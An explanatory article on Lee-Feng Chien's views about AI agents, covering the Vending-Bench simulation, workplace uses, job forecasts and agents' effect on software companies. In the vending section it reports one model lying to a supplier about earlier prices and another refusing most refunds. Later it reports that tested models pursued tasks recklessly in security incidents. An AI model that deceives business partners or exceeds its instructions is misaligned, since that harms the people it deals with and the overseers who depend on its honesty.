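# Lee-Feng Chien on AI agents and the next phase of AI applications

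## What does Lee-Feng Chien mean by AI moving from answering to acting?

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who specialises in language technology. He ran Google's Taiwan office from 2005 to 2020 and has since often spoken to business audiences about artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025, much of what he tells them has been about AI agents. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools, such as email, a calendar or a company's database. A chatbot, the kind of AI system most people used first, answers questions in conversation and leaves the action to the user. Both are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language.

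Chien worked on language models long before large language models existed. He earned his doctorate in 1991 with research on Chinese language models, according to *Dancing with AI* (2024), an announcement by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, of a lecture he was to give there. At Google he oversaw the development of Chinese search worldwide. Since retiring from the company, he has sat on the boards of AI start-ups including iKala and Appier, an AI software firm listed in Japan. He has also served on the Economic Development Committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet.

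Chien helps to direct Appier, which sells AI software and so stands to gain when companies follow his advice to take up AI. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but it does give him an interest in the market he describes. His role on the cabinet committee also lets him influence government policy, where a mistaken forecast would do more harm than in a lecture hall. His years at Google may also affect his choice of examples, since most of them involve Google's Gemini models.

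### From an advanced search engine to an agent

In 2023 Chien described something much more modest than an agent in an interview on Taiwan's National Education Radio, transcribed in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」* (2023). He explained that a language model plays a game of finishing the sentence. After "the weather today is very" it predicts "good" or "bad", and if the user has mentioned wind and heavy rain it chooses "bad". He said listeners could picture ChatGPT as an advanced search engine, although it isn't one. A search engine finds pages for the user to read, whereas ChatGPT saves the user that reading by putting together an answer from similar texts it has already gone through.

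Chien said nobody should ask ChatGPT about trains from Taipei to Kaohsiung, because it had learned from old data. If asked for Taiwan's ten richest people, it would invent names, since such a list has to come from a database. He also said it could not reason or plan, and could do mathematics only occasionally. Language models, in his view, might cover a tenth of human abilities. He allowed that other methods might achieve the rest within a few years, but his working assumption was that machines would not do so in his lifetime.

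By his own later account, reasoning and planning did not take that long. In the slide deck *企業AI賦能與未來人才* (roughly, "AI empowerment for companies and the talent of the future"), Chien (簡) lists language understanding, reading, question answering and mathematics for 2024, and reasoning, planning and agency for 2025. The deck went online in January 2026 and draws on material from 2025, so he was describing a change he thought had already happened, not predicting it.

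His evidence is mostly contest results. Gemini reached silver-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad in 2024. A year later, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached gold standard there and at the world programming finals. For programming, he also describes a progression from single lines of code in 2022 to whole sections in 2023, simple applications spread over several files in 2024, and entire codebases in 2025. The distinction between his two years is less clear than his slide suggests. Olympiad silver already takes a good deal of reasoning, and in both years the systems were still answering questions set by someone else. The programming progression is better evidence for a move towards acting, because restructuring a codebase means making many changes that have to fit together.

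Most of Chien's dated remarks on agents come from 2025. The announcement of his lecture on 30 August 2024 proposed 2024 as "the year of human-AI collaboration" and recommended AI as a "co-pilot", which leaves the person in control. By June 2025 he was discussing reasoning and the era of agents in a conversation from the Computex trade fair, published by Advantech (2025), a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers.

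An interview from the spring of 2025 falls somewhere between the two. Chi (紀) and Chang (張) report in *1%使用者擁99%資源* that Chien wanted people to become like the trainers in Pokémon, each teaching AI helpers in their own way. A skilled user who needed a report on American tariffs would have several AI systems compete to write the best version, or have AI check whether the content was true. In that example the person still does the planning, dividing up the work, assigning it and picking the winner. In the deck, the person becomes a conductor who can manage both AI and human colleagues.

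### The three parts of an agent

Chien lists understanding, planning and reasoning on his slide about the step from question answering to agents. He writes that better reasoning and planning have made agents that carry out tasks feasible, and he briefly lists consumer and company tasks without working through any of them. Chen (陳) (2026), in *AI代理（AI Agent）是什麼*, an explainer in the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*, gives an example from office work in which a journalist has to arrange an interview.

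The journalist can ask a chatbot to write a polite invitation. However good its answers are, she still has to send the invitation, read the reply, compare calendars and find a room herself, then go back to the chatbot for a list of questions.

With an agent, she states the result she wants, which is an hour with this person, on this subject, before Friday. To understand the request, the agent has to make it definite and fill in what she left unsaid, such as that the hour must also suit her own calendar. It then plans the steps, sending the invitation first, setting the time once the guest replies, and then booking the room, while preparing the questions in parallel. Reasoning is needed when something goes wrong. If the guest cancels on Wednesday, the agent has to work out that the room booking is now useless, that the questions can still be used, and that meeting before Friday may no longer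 be possible, in which case it should ask her. If the subject changes instead, the agent can keep the booking but needs new questions.

Chien's three words describe how an agent thinks and assume that it can act. Chen names planning, memory, tools and action as the four elements of an agent. Without memory, an agent would forget on Wednesday what it had agreed on Monday, and without access to email and a calendar, it could describe the interview but not arrange it. Perhaps Chien thought the thinking was the bottleneck, since email and calendars had existed for decades. The omission matters to a company because someone has to decide which accounts an agent may use and what it may do there without asking.

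Small errors also add up over long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job, it will complete a ten-step job about 60% of the time. Chen quotes Harrison Chase, co-founder of the agent software company LangChain, as saying that people still have to step in because agents are not reliable enough, but that an agent is not useful enough if they step in too often.

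Agents have since spread well beyond demonstrations. In October 2026 Lee Hung-yi, who teaches machine learning at National Taiwan University, defined them much as Chien did in Newtalk's *出一張嘴就完工、還會自訂KPI…揭密AI代理人最強實用現場* (2026). He said people used to tell a computer how to do something, but now they tell an agent the goal and the result they expect, and it plans, uses tools and finishes the task. He added that the agent can also check its work by setting its own targets and testing whether it has met them, which Chien's three words leave out.

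### A ladder of five steps

Chien also lists five steps under a heading about the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any complex task a person can. The steps are chat, reasoning, agency, creation and management, so agents come third. The heading ends with a question mark.

The steps closely follow a scale from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported the scale in July 2024, and Chen reproduces it.

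| Chien's step | OpenAI's level | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (聊天) | Chatbots | AI that can hold a conversation |
| Reasoning (推理) | Reasoners | AI that solves problems as people do |
| Agency (代理) | Agents | AI that takes the right actions, using tools |
| Creation (創造) | Innovators | AI that helps to invent |
| Management (管理) | Organizations | AI that does the work of an organisation |

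The order is identical and the first four steps match almost word for word, so the ladder seems to be OpenAI's in Chien's wording. It was at least a year old when he used it. In July 2024, OpenAI placed itself on the first level and very near the second, which fits his view that reasoning arrived in 2025, give or take some months.

Chien's steps differ from OpenAI's only at the top, where his is management and OpenAI's is the work of an organisation. His requires less, because an organisation's work also includes everything that managers tell other people to do. His main example, a single agent that runs a small shop, could count as management in his sense while falling far short of an organisation in OpenAI's.

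### The vending-machine test

On a slide headed "From Utility Problems to Real-World Economy Tasks", Chien presents Google's Gemini 3 model as the operator of a virtual vending machine. The model buys stock, sets prices, manages the inventory and deals with customers. Chien uses the example to illustrate a change of viewpoint, from that of a developer or user to that of an operations manager. The slide also shows an unlabeled figure, "$5000", next to the model's name.

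The test comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, both simulated and real. The first version of the test appeared in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025). They wanted to know why models that did so well on hard exam questions had not become digital co-workers, and they suspected that the models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to stay on course through a long job. So they chose a business in which each task is easy. The agents' performance still often deteriorated over long periods. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) makes the same distinction as Chien, between answering a question about how to run a business and keeping one operating.

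Chien's slide shows the harder second version. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the rules. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, and moves the goods from storage into the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or attempt a bait and switch, deliveries come late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance on the last day.

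Gemini 3 finished with $5,478, about eleven times its starting $500, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Chien's "$5000" is therefore either the final balance, rounded down, or the gain of $4,978, rounded up. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Gemini 3 made less than a tenth of that, so it was a weak manager, but it stayed solvent and coherent for a year, which supports Chien's claim that such agents had become feasible.

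Scores have climbed quickly since. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' table with an average of $15,515, nearly three times Gemini 3's result and about a quarter of the human estimate. The smaller GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A simulated year cost $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol.

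A simulation is good for this sort of comparison because every model gets the same $500 and rules, Andon Labs can repeat the year several times to average out luck, and nobody loses money. But the final balance is a crude measure. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test of vending agents, starts from the complaint that end results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Some of the money also comes from conduct that a real company would have to answer for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, refused most refunds. In the simulation, a cheated supplier cannot sue and an angry customer cannot warn the whole office. But GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, and Andon Labs found that it never lied.

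Agents run into further problems with real machines. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven in the offices of AI firms and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but people could restock the machines for a fee. In another trial, one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and a second agent supervised it as chief executive. They started with $1,000. Futurism reported in February 2026 that the business failed after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Chien's own slide on what AI does badly lists contact with the real world first.

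## Which work did he expect agents to take on inside companies?

In his deck of 2025 material, Chien (簡) lists five jobs for agents inside companies: record-keeping, scheduling, analysis, auditing and early warning. Nearly all of this work happens on a screen. For consumers, he lists shopping, looking for a job or a home, and filling in forms.

Most of the five tasks are easy to picture in a firm that buys parts. A minute-taking agent records that a supplier has promised delivery by 3 May. An auditing agent compares invoices with orders and finds an invoice that the supplier has sent twice. An early-warning agent sees on 20 April that the parts haven't left the factory and tells the buyer in time to look elsewhere. People can do all of this, but they rarely do it thoroughly, because it is tedious and there is so much of it. Mistakes also do fairly little harm as long as the agent only reports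 what it finds, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. Scheduling carries a little more risk because the agent changes other people's calendars. Analysis is the vaguest task, since it could mean adding up sales by region or recommending that the firm close a factory.

### Three teams of a person and an agent

Chien expected agents to do such work alongside people, at least in 2025. In the examples on his "Human-AI Teaming" slide, one agent checks facts in a database for a customer service employee, another analyses data for a marketing manager who places advertisements, and a third collects and assesses applications for a recruiter. Each person tells the agent what to do in ordinary conversation.

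The customer service pair gets a single line on the slide, so an invented case may help. A woman phones an appliance shop to ask for a free repair of her broken dehumidifier. The employee asks the agent whether the warranty still covers it. The agent finds that she bought the machine fourteen months ago with a twelve-month warranty. It also finds that the shop replaced the compressor in the eighth month, and that the shop gives new parts their own one-year warranty. It reports both facts and shows the records. The employee asks the woman what noise the machine made before it stopped, decides that the compressor is probably to blame, and promises a free repair. The agent then books a technician and writes up the call.

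Here the agent looks things up and does the paperwork, while the employee talks to the customer and decides. An employee in a hurry might have stopped at the first date and refused. The agent could also have asked about the noise, but then the shop would let software decide who pays for repairs.

In marketing, the agent and the manager divide the work in much the same way. The agent finds that an advertisement sells more on weekday evenings, and the manager decides whether to move money there. Recruiting is harder to divide because Chien has the agent assess applicants as well as collect their papers. If 200 people apply and the agent puts forward ten to the recruiter, it has in effect turned down 190 people whose applications nobody has read. The recruiter could read a sample of the rejected applications, but Chien doesn't discuss that.

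### What agents lack

Chien attributes AI's strengths and weaknesses to what it learns from, which he estimates is equivalent to a hundred million books. That makes it good at reading, summarising and answering questions. He says its weak points are the link to the real world, the tacit knowledge inside companies (what people know from practice but have not written down), knowledge of the physical world, and human dexterity and empathy.

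All of these could cause trouble with the dehumidifier. The database may show that the technician visited on Tuesday when he went to the wrong address. Longtime staff may know that the shop never charges the hotel that buys forty machines a year, though there is no rule about it. The agent can quote the manual on compressors but may not recognise the rattle of a failing one. A person still has to open the machine and perhaps calm its owner down.

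Some of these weaknesses look more lasting than others. A company can reduce the first two by keeping better records and getting experienced staff to explain the exceptions they make. Physical skill depends on robots, and Chien's slides suggest that he didn't think it would stay out of reach. They show a humanoid robot that moves boxes for Amazon, and Waymo's driverless taxis, whose paid rides he says rose from 150,000 to 250,000 a week. He is firmest about empathy, which he called irreplaceable in June 2026. That may be right for a frightened patient, but a customer with a broken dehumidifier might well care more about a quick answer than about empathy.

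### Who keeps judging

Chien also worries about what agents will do to the people who use them. His deck has a slide on "outsourcing the brain", a phrase he was already using in 2023. The slide begins with calculation, memory and reading, moves on to learning, and ends with decisions and thinking. Few people mind leaving sums to a calculator, but a manager who stops making decisions will in time find it hard to tell good ones from bad.

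In June 2026, Chien told staff of China Medical University and its hospitals that doctors must not accept a language model's judgements wholesale, because the model works with probabilities and occasional errors are part of its normal operation. This account comes from 中央社's *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026), a press release that Taiwan's Central News Agency distributed, so some of the wording may be a publicist's. As a safeguard in schools, Chien suggested that teachers ask students to explain the logic of their homework aloud the day after they hand it in. A manager could do the same with an employee who hands in an agent's analysis.

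Errors are normal, but models have become much more reliable since Chien began giving these talks. Rarer errors can be harder to catch, because someone who has read ninety-nine correct reports is likely to read the hundredth less carefully. Chien's own deck shows how easily people can become careless about checking. One slide cites only "Answer by Gemini" for its claims that the most skilled users of AI have halved the time it takes to discover a drug and cut the design of a building from two weeks to six hours.

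His warnings are about wrong answers and people who stop thinking. Neither his slides nor the accounts of his June 2026 talks mention agents that exceed their instructions. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly in several security incidents during testing. Checking an agent's final answer will not reveal this behaviour, so a company also has to limit its agents' access and record their actions.

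### Where the 2.5% comes from

According to one of Chien's slides, AI affects 2.5% of white-collar work. He adds that it affects entry-level jobs in knowledge services most and has little effect on manufacturing. The slide is dated 13 August 2025 and includes a link to the American bank Goldman Sachs.

The 2.5% figure appears in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) as a share of all US employment, not just white-collar jobs. The bank's economists estimated that this share would be at risk if the AI uses of the time spread across the economy and employers cut jobs in proportion to the efficiency they gained. Since the jobs at risk are mostly in offices, the white-collar share must be higher. If half of all jobs were white-collar and every loss fell among them, 5% of white-collar jobs would be at risk.

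"Affected" is also the wrong word for a job at risk of disappearing. The same economists expected generative AI to raise labour productivity by about 15% once companies had fully adopted it, which implies that it would change far more jobs than it would remove. The 2.5% covers only what companies were already doing with AI in the summer of 2025. The baseline estimate for wide adoption was that 6–7% of workers would lose their jobs to AI, ranging from 3% to 14% under other assumptions. If agents spread as Chien expected, the larger estimate is more relevant, so his slide understates his case.

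He was closer on which jobs are exposed. His slide names customer service, accounting and auditing, legal work, software, and several kinds of assistant, nearly all of which are also among the bank's high-risk occupations. The bank expected unemployment to rise only temporarily, by half a percentage point during the transition. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* estimated that over the past year AI had slowed American job growth by about 16,000 a month and added 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

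Freelancers seem to have felt the change sooner than employees, since a company can stop ordering articles from outside without dismissing anyone. Chien cites *Harvard Business Review* figures from November 2024: a 21% fall in freelance jobs, and a 30% fall in freelance writing jobs.

### How many Taiwanese companies used agents in 2025

Few Taiwanese companies had such teams when Chien was describing them. INSIDE's *AI Agent 元年* (2025), a white paper from a Taiwanese technology news site, draws on answers from 157 decision-makers between August and November 2025 and on interviews with about twenty brands. Of the companies, 43.3% used AI tools, but only 15.9% used agents. About 70% were unclear about their budget for agents, and nearly 40% could not find a use for them. Decision-makers also worried more about false output than they cared about efficiency, which suggests that Chien's advice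 to keep checking would have met little resistance.

The survey is small. The 15.9% comes to about 25 companies, and even with a random sample the true share could be from about 10% to 22%. INSIDE produced the paper with SUPER 8 Studio, a technology vendor whose own work fills a chapter of case studies. As a vendor, SUPER 8 Studio has some interest in showing a gap that companies need help to close.

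Surveys by larger vendors give much higher numbers. Google Cloud found that 78% of Taiwanese companies that use generative AI had adopted agents, compared with 64% across Asia-Pacific, Taiwan News reported. Part of the difference arises because Google left out companies that don't use generative AI. But if all of INSIDE's agent users also use AI tools, they make up only about 37% of its AI tool users, still less than half of Google's figure. Google's definition of agents may explain some of the remaining gap, because it includes software that helps users automate tasks, and a good deal of that software doesn't plan or decide anything. Google also sells a platform for building agents.

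Companies' plans for agents were well ahead of their actual use. In a survey by the network equipment maker Cisco, 82% of Taiwanese companies planned to deploy agents, according to Jing and Chan's *AI infrastructure debt threatens rapid agent adoption*. Many such plans never get past the trial stage. IDC's *AI Platforms Provide Launchpad for Wider AI Integration Across Asia’s Enterprises* (2025) reported that 23% of AI applications in Asia-Pacific had gone from trial to regular use. INSIDE's finding that so many companies lacked a use for agents also shows the limits of a list like Chien's. An entry such as "auditing" gives a company a rough idea of where to look, but someone who knows the business still has to find the particular invoices worth giving to an agent.

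### His bolder claims of 2026

By the summer of 2026 Chien was claiming far more. At a trade fair in Taipei on 24 June, he said that, with agents, one person in Taiwan was already doing the work of ten or even a hundred, and that Silicon Valley had cases of one person doing the work of a thousand. He added that, with enough computing power, a team of three might do what had taken 300,000. Fu (傅) (2026), in *簡立峰：哆啦A夢在路上，快來了！*, reports these numbers without saying how anyone measured them. They may be true of some tasks, such as writing a first version of a program. But if they describe a person's whole job, they are hard to reconcile with his advice the next day that doctors must keep judging what AI tells them. Someone who does the work of ten has 48 minutes of an eight-hour day to check what used to be one colleague's daily output, and someone who does the work of a hundred has less than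 five.

In the same talk he argued that the first profitable agents would do highly paid knowledge work, such as that of professional analysts, rather than everyday errands for consumers. Agents use far more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes and by which its use is priced, than a chatbot does to answer a question. Spending $20 on tokens is worthwhile if it saves an analyst a day, but not if it only books a table for dinner. Spending in AI research fits his argument. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day. Cheaper models weaken the argument, though. One of them ran Andon Labs' simulated vending machine for a year for $104, so agents may soon be profitable for everyday errands too.

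In his 2025 slides, Chien emphasised entry-level jobs. He now said that everyone whose Chinese job title ends in 師 (roughly "master"), including lawyers, doctors and accountants, would be hit hard. He reasoned that companies buy much of their financial, legal and accounting advice from outside, and would need fewer human advisers once they had specialised agents. He expected the professionals who remained to serve more clients and earn more.

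Goldman Sachs's 2025 list supports his forecast for accountants but contradicts it for medicine, placing radiologists and pharmacists among the occupations least at risk. The bank also noted in April 2026 that where AI helps workers instead of replacing them, lower costs can increase demand and lead to more employment. Many small firms that can't afford a lawyer today might hire one at a third of the price. Chien's forecast of heavy job losses therefore depends on demand growing more slowly than each lawyer's output, and he gave no estimate of either.

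In his talk at the medical university, he predicted three stages for AI in medicine. It would first take over paperwork such as medical records, then act as a specialised agent that follows patients and their medication around the clock, and finally work with medical robots. He thought large-scale experiments with this would be almost impossible inside an existing hospital, where lives are at stake, so he advised leading institutions to build a new, fully virtual hospital outside the existing system within five years. It would run entirely on data, with physical patients making up only about 1%. Clinicians would lead it instead of programmers, because they can turn medical knowledge into instructions for AI.

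Putting clinicians in charge makes sense given his list of weak points, since much of what they know is tacit. A new hospital can also arrange its work around agents from the start. But it would mostly test the parts of medicine that AI already handles best. With so few patients there in person, the doctors would learn little about how well agents work when someone has to feel an abdomen or notice that a patient is hiding something.

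### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI's researchers do the sort of highly paid knowledge work that Chien thought would pay first, and the company measures how much of it agents complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, shows fast but uneven progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

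Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but in only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a training run closely resembles what Chien called early warning in 2025. His modest list of company tasks therefore fits these results better than his later talk of one person replacing a hundred.

About two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person's help. But a researcher who gives an agent twenty of the shorter tasks and gets nine back finished saves a lot of time if she can quickly tell which nine they are. She can often check code by running it, whereas a lawyer who gets twenty contracts back from an agent may have to read them all.

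## What did he think agents would do to software companies?

On one slide in his deck of 2025 material, Chien (簡) contrasts 2011, when every industry was turning into a software business, with 2025, when software businesses are turning into AI businesses. He was blunter in a lecture on 3 December 2025. According to a listener's notes, he said that software used to eat the world and now AI eats software, and that AI would replace any software company that did not become an AI company.

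The slide doesn't explain the choice of 2011, but the year almost certainly comes from the phrase in the lecture, which the American investor Marc Andreessen (2011) made famous that August with his essay *Why Software Is Eating the World*. He argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy, partly because software had become much cheaper to run. A basic internet application that cost about $150,000 a month in 2000 cost $1,500 by 2011. Some older companies lost their business to newcomers, as the bookseller Borders did to Amazon, while others bought a newcomer, as Disney did with the animation studio Pixar. In Chien's account, software companies now face much the same choice.

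Andreessen disclosed that he had money in several of the companies he praised. He also warned that software firms themselves weren't safe, and named Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, as one of the newcomers threatening Oracle and Microsoft. Fifteen years later, Salesforce is one of the established firms that investors worry about.

### Programmers as editors

In his slide on coding, Chien says that programmers are moving from writing code to editing it, and he gives the figure "35%+". He doesn't say whose code the figure refers to, and he cites only the website of *CEO Today* magazine.

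The figure could come from Microsoft. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) described an internal presentation by the company's chief commercial officer. According to Reuters' *Microsoft racks up over $500 million in AI savings while slashing jobs*, he said AI had generated 35% of the code for new products. But the notes on Chien's December lecture mention Google's code, not Microsoft's. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts Google's share at around 30% in 2025 and 50% that autumn, so it must have passed 35% in between. Microsoft's number is the closer match, but the source remains uncertain.

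Either way, the figure was soon out of date. *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) reports that AI was generating 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, and that chief executive Sundar Pichai said engineers were now supervising teams of agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by January some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and only edited it. Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent, said he no longer made even small edits by hand, so his work had already moved beyond the "editor" role Chien described.

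These companies all sell AI, however, and their engineers aren't typical. Trending Topics' *AI-Written Code Surges to 29% in US Software Development, Study Reveals* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the US as a whole. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 400 engineers for a 2026 report. Of those who could answer, 52% said AI tools had helped with no more than a quarter of their organisation's new code. But at companies with fewer than ten engineers, 45% said AI had generated more than half. A small company often starts from nothing, while a large one has twenty years of old code that an agent must not break. If that difference lasts, lower coding costs will help challengers more than the established firms they compete with.

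The slide covers only the programmer's job, not how cheap code affects the companies that sell it. Andrew Wilkinson, co-founder of Tiny, a company that invests in and buys software firms, discussed that effect in November 2026. 自由時報's *科技投資人示警：AI吞噬，SaaS黃金時代將終結* (2026) recounts his examples. One engineer used Claude to build seven free counterparts to Adobe programs, including Photoshop, in about ten days. Someone else spent about 50 hours and an estimated $11,700 in model fees on a spreadsheet program with formulas and pivot tables. The Adobe counterparts are early test versions, and their maker says they can't yet replace Photoshop for professionals. Nobody has checked the spreadsheet program against every function in Excel. Wilkinson calculates that AI could generate such a program in eight seconds by 2031 if recent progress continues at the same rate.

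### Shopping inside an assistant

Chien calls AI shopping "a new game changer" in the deck. His examples are shopping in Google's Gemini, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT (with Walmart), and Buy with Pro from the AI search company Perplexity. In each case the customer shops inside the assistant, which recommends and compares products and handles the payment.

Suppose a man asks his AI assistant for a quiet rice cooker for two people. It suggests three, explains that the cheapest has only a six-month guarantee, and pays for the one he picks. He never opens a shop's website, so the shop can't show him a banner or offer him a rice spoon at the checkout. To sell to him, the shop has to get its cooker onto the assistant's list. Much of the software that shops now pay for, such as product pages and search boxes, is no use to a customer who never visits the site.

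Chien supports the slide with a figure from the consultancy Capgemini, which reported in 2025 that 71% of consumers wanted generative AI in their shopping. Capgemini earns money by helping retailers install generative AI. Wanting advice on rice cookers is also very different from letting software spend one's money.

### His 2026 remarks on agents as buyers

On 24 June 2026, Chien said that advertisers might in future target agents instead of people, 傅 reports. A celebrity endorsement doesn't help an agent compare guarantees. The agent needs accurate specifications, prices and stock levels in a form that software can read. That sounds healthier than most advertising, provided the company behind the assistant doesn't sell places on the list of three.

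He also cited a forecast by the research and advisory firm Gartner that AI would act as an intermediary in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported the forecast the previous October, along with an estimate that these purchases would be worth more than $15 trillion. Gartner, which sells advice to companies that such a forecast alarms, presented it at its own conference, according to Digital Commerce 360.

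Gartner (2026) reported that 45% of the 646 business buyers it surveyed in August and September 2025 had used AI in a recent purchase. Some of them may only have asked a chatbot to summarise a brochure. If that counts as mediation, Gartner's forecast of 90% by 2028 is quite plausible. If the agent has to choose the supplier and place the order, Gartner is expecting most of the world's purchasing departments to hand over their main job within about three years. In the same survey, 67% of buyers preferred to buy without a salesperson, which suggests that most would accept having less contact with one.

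Agents that can pay have only just become widely available to consumers. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That fast uptake shows that people are curious about agents, but it doesn't show how much money they trust them with, because some may only want help with email.

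### A hundred seats

Many software companies sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription, often at a fixed price per user, or "seat". Agents threaten this arrangement because they can reduce the number of users. For example, a firm with 100 seats at $50 a month each would pay $5,000 a month. If it replaced 40 employees with agents and cut their seats, its bill would fall to $3,000. The software company would lose 40% of its income from this customer, even though its program handled as much work as before.

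To recover the money, the software company could raise the price of the remaining 60 seats to about $83, which would give the customer a good reason to look elsewhere. Or it could charge $2,000 a month for what the agents do. The customer could easily afford that, since it would be saving $160,000 a month if each of the 40 employees cost $4,000. But whoever supplies the agents will want a share of the saving too. The software company loses the revenue only if the customer cuts staff. If the customer keeps all 100 people and has them take on more work, it still needs 100 seats.

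This pricing argument comes from other people and doesn't appear in Chien's deck or in the accounts of his December 2025 and June 2026 talks. 自由時報 attributes a more extreme version to Wilkinson, in which one manager and five agents replace a customer service or sales team of 30, and the company cancels 29 seats. Since Tiny buys software firms, pessimism about their future lowers the prices it pays, though it also hurts the firms it already owns.

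Agents threaten seats most where the amount of work is fixed. Mike Cannon-Brookes, chief executive of the software company Atlassian, puts customer service software at high risk, according to 阿峰老師's newsletter summary in *Atlassian 市值蒸發 400 億*. A company receives a limited number of complaints a day, so it needs fewer staff if it handles them faster. He considers personnel software such as Workday's fairly safe, because an employer pays a few dollars a month for every employee, regardless of how much they produce. He argues that software development has no fixed amount of work, because a company that can build three times as many features will build them. This conclusion is convenient for him, since Atlassian sells mainly to software developers, but the distinction between fixed and expandable work is useful.

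### What software firms charged and earned in 2026

Wilkinson's sum works only if the five agents use the software for free, but software companies are starting to charge for agents' use while keeping per-seat pricing. Atlassian announced in September 2026 that it would charge for AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some customer requests that an agent resolves on its own. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* that billing for most of this was due to begin on 3 December, on top of subscriptions. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) describes how Salesforce sells its agents by credit, conversation, user or solved problem, and how monday.com now combines seats with AI credits. Ducellier (2026) reports in *Workday : de l’IA gratuite, en attendant qu’elle paie* that Workday gives some of its AI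 away to get customers used to agents and plans to charge more next year, though it hasn't made clear how.

Salesforce is a good test of whether agents are hurting software companies, because its customers buy per-user licences for the sales and service staff whom agents might replace. Its revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion in the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026. Informatica, a newly acquired company, contributed $470 million of that, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, growth would have been 8 or 9%. Salesforce forecast growth of 8–10% for the next quarter, less than analysts had hoped, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026).

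That is a slowdown rather than a collapse. Chief executive Marc Benioff, who has an interest in saying so, called the company's seats "durable". He also said contracts had become longer. That would delay any decline in paid seats, because a customer that has laid off 40 people may have to keep paying for their seats until the contract ends.

Investors have been much more pessimistic than the sales figures suggest. In February 2026 an article by Citrini Research triggered a sell-off that wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of SaaS firms within days, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*. Share prices reflect guesses about profits many years away, so the sell-off shows that many investors agree with Chien, but not that he is right.

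### Can established firms supply the agents themselves?

A company that has kept ten years of customer records in Salesforce can't easily leave, and an agent is of little use to it without those records. The business school INSEAD similarly objects that the gloomy forecasts assume a world without friction. Salesforce already sells agents that work on its customers' data. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. Earlier company figures put yearly sales of its agent and data products at nearly $3.9 billion, which would be about 8% of the revenue it expects this year.

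It is also buying companies that have what it lacks. According to Wheatley, it completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer service start-up, during the quarter and has agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, went further and decided to close its email program and concentrate on agents, after finding that more than half the program's users let agents handle their mail and no longer opened the inbox. Both companies are doing what Chien said software firms must do.

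Software investors naturally like this side of the argument. In *Death of Software. Nah*, published by Andreessen's own investment firm, Sinofsky (2026) compares AI with earlier upheavals such as online retail and streaming, and accuses the pessimists of rushing towards a theoretical end state.

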